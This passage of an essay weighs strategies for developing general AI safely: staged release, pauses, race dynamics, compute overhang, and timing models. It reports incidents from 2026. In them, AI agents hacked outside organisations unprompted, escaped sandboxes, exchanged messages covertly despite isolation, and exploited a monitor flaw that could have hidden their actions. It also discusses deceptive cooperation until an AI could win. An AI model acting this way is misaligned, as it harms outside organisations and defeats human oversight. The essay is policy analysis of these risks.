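The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AI will not suddenly transform the world when it reaches a particular level of ability. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first test clearly showed that it worked. People would probably recognise general AI only in retrospect, from its gradual effects. The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is a general AI fits this description well, because nothing else depended on who was right.

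*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) supports this approach by arguing that a system's abilities give it power over the world only as people adopt it, and that adoption is slow because organisations have to change. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, since owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Safety-critical industries change even more slowly. Slow adoption gives people time to notice faults and correct them with familiar tools such as audits, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system may access.

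Slow adoption is a good reply to anyone who expects a general AI to remake the economy in a week, but it helps less with an agent that does damage before anyone has adopted it. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so the slow pace at which hospitals and factories adopt AI gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedy was still ordinary security, and OpenAI did respond by isolating its agents better and cutting their permissions. But the agents had escaped from an environment that OpenAI already meant to be isolated.

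### Sutskever's change of mind

Sutskever initially favoured the opposite approach. He founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to take a "straight shot" at safe superintelligence, releasing and selling nothing until it had built one. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he still saw merit in this plan. He said that selling products draws companies into a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while a company outside the market can concentrate on research until it is ready to come out.

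He gave two reasons why he might nevertheless change his company's plan. The practical one was that superintelligence might take a long time. The other was that the world benefits from having powerful AI in use, partly because people find future AI so hard to imagine. He thought reading an essay about what AI will do had nothing like the effect of watching an AI do it. Over the previous year he had come to give more weight to releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, governments and the public would want to act and the companies would become "much more paranoid". OpenAI twice suspended training in the following year, which supports his prediction, though accidents inside the company prompted this more than any product did.

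Patel put the engineering case more strongly than Sutskever had. He couldn't think of another field in which people made something safe mostly by thinking about it beforehand. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they used to, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used them, saw them fail and fixed them. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that plans differ only in what to release first.

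That difference matters a great deal because he wants to release a superintelligence that resembles a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows rather little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. In the ordinary cycle, developers test a fixed version and then release it. A system that keeps learning after its release soon differs from the one the testers examined. They would have to test how it learns, or keep testing it for as long as anybody uses it.

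The company's conduct has changed less than its founder's opinions. In July 2026 Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* reported that the company had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. Nvidia invested after getting rare access to its secret research, and agreed to supply hardware that should increase its capacity to train models tenfold. In August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* quoted an investor who expected a first model within days, and reported speculation that the model could update its own parameters as it read, but Sutskever said nothing. Singh's October article, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the company's total funding at $8 billion and quotes its promise of "one goal and one product", but names no model.

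So a few investors have seen this AI, but the public, whom Sutskever wanted to persuade, has not. Globes also reported that some of his backers were thought to be pressing him for a product. If so, raising $8 billion from investors may have brought back some of the commercial pressure that the straight shot was meant to avoid.

### The failures of 2026

The step-by-step method is meant to help developers find problems while they are small. The incidents below are a fair test of whether it does. Most come from Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported the one at Anthropic in July.

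| When | What happened | How it came out, or what followed |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| June | An intrusion into an Australian public health portal | Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for reporting it slowly |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
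| Summer | OpenAI's agents browsed US federal websites without permission and tried to hack one | OpenAI acknowledged it in September |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access | OpenAI contained it and suspended training of its most capable models |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra frequently ignored instructions | OpenAI abandoned the release on 28 September |

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, which nobody had told them to attack. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought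 were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Continuity may be a weaker assumption for groups like this than for single models, because a small gain in each agent's skill could allow a much larger gain in what the group can do.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and, according to The Straits Times, has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. California has sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that number, and it may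 well include minor events as well as serious ones.

The damage in these accounts, intrusions into computer systems, is serious but recoverable. In that sense the failures came early. But several went unnoticed, or at least unreported, for weeks, so the step-by-step method worked as intended only because the agents did little harm in the meantime.

Detection seems to have improved. In September OpenAI itself contained the runaway agent, and its internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. The second case shows the cycle working as its defenders say it should. But Astra was an upgrade to a model that had been on sale for less than a month, and it followed instructions too poorly to be released. What developers learn from one version evidently doesn't carry over automatically to the next.

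The July attack also showed that the safeguards came too late. Staged release protects the public from a model that is dangerous to use, but these models caused damage before they were released. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and the company first judged on 7 August, more than three weeks after the attack, that Astra might have reached it.

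### Whether the repairs held

OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed vulnerable shared services, and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security reports that these measures caused significant costs and delays. They didn't prevent another escape. A month later an agent reached the internet through a configuration error, although this escape was much smaller and OpenAI dealt with it faster.

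OpenAI announced a second pause in training on 25 September. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in a compression tool that much web software uses, which shows how much a sealed environment depends on other people's code. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, published the findings of a trial review from earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

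OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found opposite safety trends between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's best evidence of improvement is its test of whether models go beyond their permitted target, which Sol often did and Astra never did. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and run both models in a full simulation. In those tests, Sol completed an attack on outside targets that nobody had asked for in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%.

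Both results can be right. The institute counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it made no more attempts. OpenAI was testing for a known failure, which it had strong reason to train out of the model. The comparison suggests that developers can greatly reduce a fault they have identified while the next model gets better at causing a related kind of harm.

The observed rate of misconduct can also fall because monitors catch less of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its tasks and monitors catch 80% of those cases, so the observed rate is 8%. If the next model misbehaves just as often but monitors catch only 20% of cases, the observed rate falls to 2%, which could be mistaken for progress. This problem arises when people can recognise misconduct only by reading the reasoning that frontier models write out before they answer. It doesn't affect tests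 that record the action itself, as OpenAI's did.

That is why Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning is more troubling than any single incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on proposals by Altman and Brockman, says OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. The company now suggests that developers should have to show that people can still monitor a model before it passes a first agreed limit of ability. If monitoring keeps getting worse, later rounds of the cycle will provide less information than earlier ones, when the models are more dangerous.

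Outside examiners could make up some of the loss. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, OpenAI limits who they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it follows its own safety rules.

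### AI systems that repair AI systems

If models improve faster than people can examine them, developers will need AI to do much of the examining. Shah and colleagues already plan for this, and OpenAI expects its models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

The most encouraging result comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which AI systems did the alignment work themselves and mitigated all ten of the failures that the study targeted. However, a method that worked on only three-quarters of such failures would still mitigate ten in a row about 6% of the time. The AI systems were also given their targets, and reducing a failure is easier than discovering it. Nobody had listed attacking Hugging Face, for example, as a fault to look for.

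Mowshowitz, however, notes a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI turned out to be better at making models more capable than at making them safe, each turn of the cycle would add more risk than it removed. Drexler's warning about reviewers that share the designer's training applies to guard models too, so developers would need people to check a random sample of the guards' work.

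### Who pays for caution

A pause costs money, and the developer that pauses can't be sure its competitors will do the same. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI was under competitive pressure. The day after it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched a mid-range model at a fifth of its flagship's price. Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue in the second quarter, by $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Gulf News. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records the sale in November.

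In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as models become more capable. Semafor reported that under the rewritten policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

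The reasoning has some merit, because a safety-minded company that drops out loses its influence over what the others do. But each leading company can make the same argument about its rivals, and the lead at the frontier has changed hands so often that significant leads are rare. The new condition therefore suspends the promise in the circumstances Anthropic is usually in.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition always works against safety. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has prospered while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents. Competition encourages safety when customers and regulators can see who caused an accident. It does so less well when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, or when only the developer knows about it.

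The companies have behaved better since February than the new policy might suggest. OpenAI gave up a flagship upgrade during a price war. Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. These were real sacrifices, but the companies could choose differently next time. OpenAI's second pause ended within a week of its announcement. That may have been long enough to fix the flaws, but outsiders could not tell.

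### A failure that nobody could correct

Patel's comparison with aircraft shows both the strength and the limit of the step-by-step method. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but investigators can still find the cause and engineers can change the next aircraft. An AI that took permanent control, or helped somebody release an unstoppable disease, might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

Shah and colleagues accept that developers can't wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, and so must prepare for dangers before there is clear evidence of the abilities involved. They propose looking for the abilities and smaller failures that would come first. The Hugging Face incident was a useful failure of this kind. It was embarrassing but did limited damage, and it led OpenAI to rebuild much of its security. The approach fails if no smaller failure comes before the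 great danger, for instance if an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win, as Byrnes fears.

To see what the cycle has to achieve, suppose that the first of 30 successive releases has a 1% chance of causing a failure that can't be repaired.

| How the risk changes with each release | Chance of getting through all 30 |
|---|---|
| It halves | 98% |
| It stays the same | 74% |
| It rises by a tenth | 18% |

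The 1% figure is only an illustration. The approach depends on correction reducing the risk faster than new abilities raise it, and we can't tell from the record so far whether it does. If every release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first ten. The incidents of 2026 show how often developers caught survivable failures, which are useful to know about but are a different kind of event from a catastrophe.

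Goertzel's plan has the same difficulty, because a designed general AI would also have to run for the first time, and its builders would have had less practice with similar systems. They would rely on the design to keep the first failure mild, whereas OpenAI and its competitors rely on each model being a small step from the last. Altman and Brockman now say that even small steps may not be enough. According to InfoCom, they think a fully aligned system could still escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose a ceiling on those abilities that would rise as people come to trust safety techniques more, but they leave open how anyone would enforce it.

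## Whether building sooner makes the transition safer

Several AI developers have argued that building general AI sooner would make the transition safer. They say that a delay lets unused computing power accumulate, that safety researchers need capable systems to study, and that a careful developer can do more good by leading the field. In 2026 some of these developers asked the industry to slow down, without giving up all of these arguments.

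### Overhang

In 2023 OpenAI sorted possible futures by whether general AI came soon or late, and by whether the "takeoff" from the first general AI to far more powerful successors was slow or fast. Many at the company thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, which gives people time to find problems and adapt. They expected an early start to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less overhang, meaning fewer unused chips for a new system to exploit all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang.

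At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues estimated, improvements in spending, hardware and algorithms together make the largest training run about 11 times more powerful each year. If governments banned large training runs for two years and all three kept improving at the same rates, the first run after the ban could be about 120 times as powerful as the last run before it.

| What continues during the ban | Growth each year | First run afterwards |
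|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 11.25 | 127 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 20 |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 9 |
| Algorithms at half the usual pace | 1.7 | 3 |

If a ban stops only large training runs, developers later make one 127-fold leap instead of two steps of about 11-fold each. If the ban also stops them from adding chips, the leap is only ninefold, less than an ordinary year's progress. It would be smaller still if researchers found fewer improvements without large runs to test their ideas on. So the overhang argument counts against a pause in training alone, but mostly not against one that also covers hardware.

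Even in the first row, the ban doesn't lead to a more powerful model than the world would have had anyway. Without a ban, developers would also have reached 127 after two years, but they would have built and studied a model of size 11 on the way. Governments could restore intermediate models by limiting each new run to three times the power of the last, with months of testing in between, so that reaching 127 would take five runs. Keeping to this schedule would be difficult because companies would own enough chips to skip it.

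The companies' own spending is hard to reconcile with a fear of overhang. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI could reply that chips in constant use aren't an overhang, and that using them reveals each improvement early. But a company can quickly move chips from serving customers to other work. If somebody found a method that let ten chips do the work of one skilled researcher, a company with 100,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, while one with ten million would gain a million. The same discovery would cause a much more abrupt change in a world with more chips, so anyone who wants a slow takeoff has a reason to limit how fast they buy them.

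The early start hasn't clearly led to a slow takeoff either. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI's help.

Defenders of an early start still saw reasons to slow down later. *Short timelines* argued that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should give up some of the earlier time to gain more of the later. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* expected that developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures". Sceptics doubted that this promise would bind anyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared it to an oil company's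 promise to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

### Learning from the real system

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses a similar idea to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two with models like these could greatly reduce the risk.

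He may underrate how much researchers can learn from weak models. The small open models that Reblitz-Richardson tested acted against their own judgement, much as larger models knowingly broke rules in other experiments. But some faults appear only in capable systems. Researchers could not have used a 2023 model to learn how 1,200 agents would behave after finding a way to exchange messages.

Researchers need real systems to study, which is a good reason to build some but a weaker reason to build the next one quickly. If they need six months to understand a model's faults and its successor arrives after three, they fall behind, even though they have more to study. They will learn something new from the successor, but it will also be more dangerous.

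One proposal would slow AI progress while still letting developers learn from more capable models. After training a much more capable model, a developer would observe a "waiting period" before using it to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts alignment and security research, so its safety researchers can use the new model first. The post adds that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

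People who agree that time is useful disagree about how much is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

### Who arrives first

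The third reason to hurry is that somebody careful should build general AI before somebody careless does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he denies that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top, means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants the company to show that responsible practices are possible and to make its competitors copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

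Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He calls even the best practices "woefully inadequate", and adds that a company in second place could still set a good example.

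*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

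A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

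*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If that comes to more than 1, everyone takes full precautions.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by *Δ*. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. It can therefore take full precautions when its lead is large, but takes almost none when it is barely ahead.

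The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more information about capabilities all make disaster likelier. However, when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If capability also matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

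The results suggest that a careful developer could make a race more dangerous by joining it, because it would add a team and might shorten the leader's lead. It could still make the race safer if it got far enough ahead, or if it cared more about safety than the teams in the model, which choose their precautions only by what they expect to gain.

The model treats precautions only as a hindrance. A reader objects in the online discussion *AI arms race* that a team may need some safety to build anything effective. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, since an AI model that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. Commercial pressure therefore encourages precautions that customers notice, but not necessarily those that would prevent a rare disaster.

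### How much time a leader's restraint buys

The time a company gains by holding back depends on how far behind its competitors are. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six months to a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones.

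Suppose the leading American company is 12 months from building a dangerous system, its nearest American rival is three months behind it, and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind it. If only the leader stops and the others continue at the same speed, the rival builds such a system after 15 months, a delay of three months. If every American company stops, the Chinese developer builds one after 21 months, a delay of nine months.

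Open models also make it less effective for a company to restrict access to its own models, as OpenAI does with Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Based on the average lag Epoch found, an open model would offer comparable abilities about three months later, and nobody could recall it. But the delay may be much longer for some abilities, since DeepSeek's open model was still far behind the best closed models on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026.

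Restraint can probably achieve more than these gaps suggest, because the followers partly depend on the leader. They read its publications, copy its methods, and sometimes train their models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. If the leader stopped, they would have less to copy. But a leader that holds back can still lose some of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

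Amodei's year or two is longer than most of these gaps. No American company could gain that much time on its own, and all of them together probably couldn't either, unless China also slowed down or the United States increased its lead.

### The case for slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned the habit of responding to one dangerous machine by building another. People who fear that somebody will build a machine that seizes control of the world can try to build a better one that seizes control first, or they can try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they would be. Grace thought the second approach was obvious enough to deserve serious consideration. Matuschak, in his notes on the essay, which share its title, highlights how people ambitious enough to think they can create something like a god often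 assume that slowing down is impossible.

Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that AI isn't like an ordinary arms race because the eventual winner may be the AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would like everyone to slow down but would lose out by doing so alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, continuing is the better choice whatever the others do, but the risk Grace describes can make slowing down better. Suppose a developer can either let a rival finish with an 80% chance of success or rush to win with a 30% chance. If it values the rival's success half as much as its own, letting the rival win is worth 0.4 and rushing is worth 0.3, so a selfish developer should slow down alone. Much of the pressure to race therefore depends on companies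 believing that they can hurry without making a disaster much more likely.

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central point, quoted in Reece (2026), was that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

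The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and takes the signatures as a sign that many employees are terrified of how fast automated research might go.

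Amodei went further in September and called for AI progress to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned group of agents could do. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that those countries then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

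### What governments and companies have done

Other company leaders agreed quickly. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman says pacing means accepting slower progress than is possible, but not stopping. He thinks companies can begin without new laws or an exemption from competition law, and will need governments mainly for international coordination.

Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". Later in September, the United States and China still agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. American companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar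 to the evaluators in his plan.

The US government had already shown that it could restrict access to AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected who could use finished models but didn't stop the companies from developing new ones.

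At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law under which officials could block the training or release of an unacceptably dangerous model. The law would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day waiting period and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland's group estimated how much these measures would delay the full automation of AI research and, later, of nearly all white-collar work. The 60-to-90-day period would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day period, if it applied throughout the takeoff, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. These are median forecasts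 with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week postponement is slightly too low. If the forecasts are roughly right, even the proposed law would provide much less than the extra year that Amodei wants.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a common perplexity limit until they understand and can monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says models developed transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7.

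Pachocki admits that companies use different data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore obey his proposed limit and still build a more dangerous system. No other developer had agreed to a limit when he made the proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, supports his proposal and says that shared standards would stop careful developers from falling behind.

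By publishing its scores, OpenAI also tells its rivals how close they are. In the race model, that knowledge makes disaster more likely. But Armstrong and colleagues also say that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, and that teams who coordinate can escape the equilibrium. Publishing capabilities is more likely to help if companies also let others verify their precautions.

### Objections to slowing down

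Amodei's main worry about slowing down is that less careful developers would take over, so he rejects a pause and wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he favours, including restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But measures to hold China back also make it less willing to cooperate. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

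Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead, so negotiators would have months rather than years to reach a deal.

Secrecy is another concern. If rules cover only public releases, a company can keep its most capable model for internal use and appear to have slowed down. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. Amodei's plan accounts for this by having evaluators examine training as well as finished models, and by applying the waiting period to work inside the company. Neither measure would reveal a secret government project. Finding one would depend mainly on tracking chips, which gets harder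 as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs.

Even a public promise can be hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run or will see the day it begins. The delay was probably real, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to them could have had legal consequences. But Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. OpenAI's plan has a similar gap. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't specify who would verify its proposed limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

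Amodei proposes giving the job to public agencies or licensed testers, with evaluators inside each company, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Lifland supports this but warns that officials would have to make disputed judgements because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would still rather the government made these judgements than companies that profit from continuing.

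## How long to wait: the timing models

People need to know both the harm and the benefit of waiting to choose between the year or two Amodei hopes to gain and the many years Lifland thinks safety would take. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate both. He puts the harm at about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without surgery but may also die on the operating table. The patient has to consider how risky the operation is, how many years it would add, and whether a better surgeon might come along while he can still wait.

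Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people alive today. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later. He simplifies the launch of superintelligence to a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone, though he accepts that the real process may be more gradual.

### Launching now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

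If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life afterwards were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

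Bostrom doesn't intend the 97% figure as a recommendation to accept almost any risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a reader that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only what would raise life expectancy. It also compares launching now with never launching, although even Yudkowsky seems to favour launching eventually.

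### Waiting for a safer launch

Now suppose that safety research reduces the risk over time. The chance of disaster starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the launch happens at time *t*, the average person can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the life expectancy afterwards.

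Setting the derivative of *E* to zero gives the best moment to launch, which is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This takes *t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) years, which is the formula in Bostrom's appendix. If the risk is already below *p*\*, the best choice is to launch at once.

As an illustration, take *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400, *r* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%. Then

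*p*\* = (0.0250 − 0.0007) / (0.0250 + 0.1) ≈ 19%,

*t*\* = 10 × ln(0.50/0.194) ≈ 9.5 years.

At that point another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the people who could have benefited would die during the year. Bostrom's own table gives 9.4 years for nearly the same case. Some of his other results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
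|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

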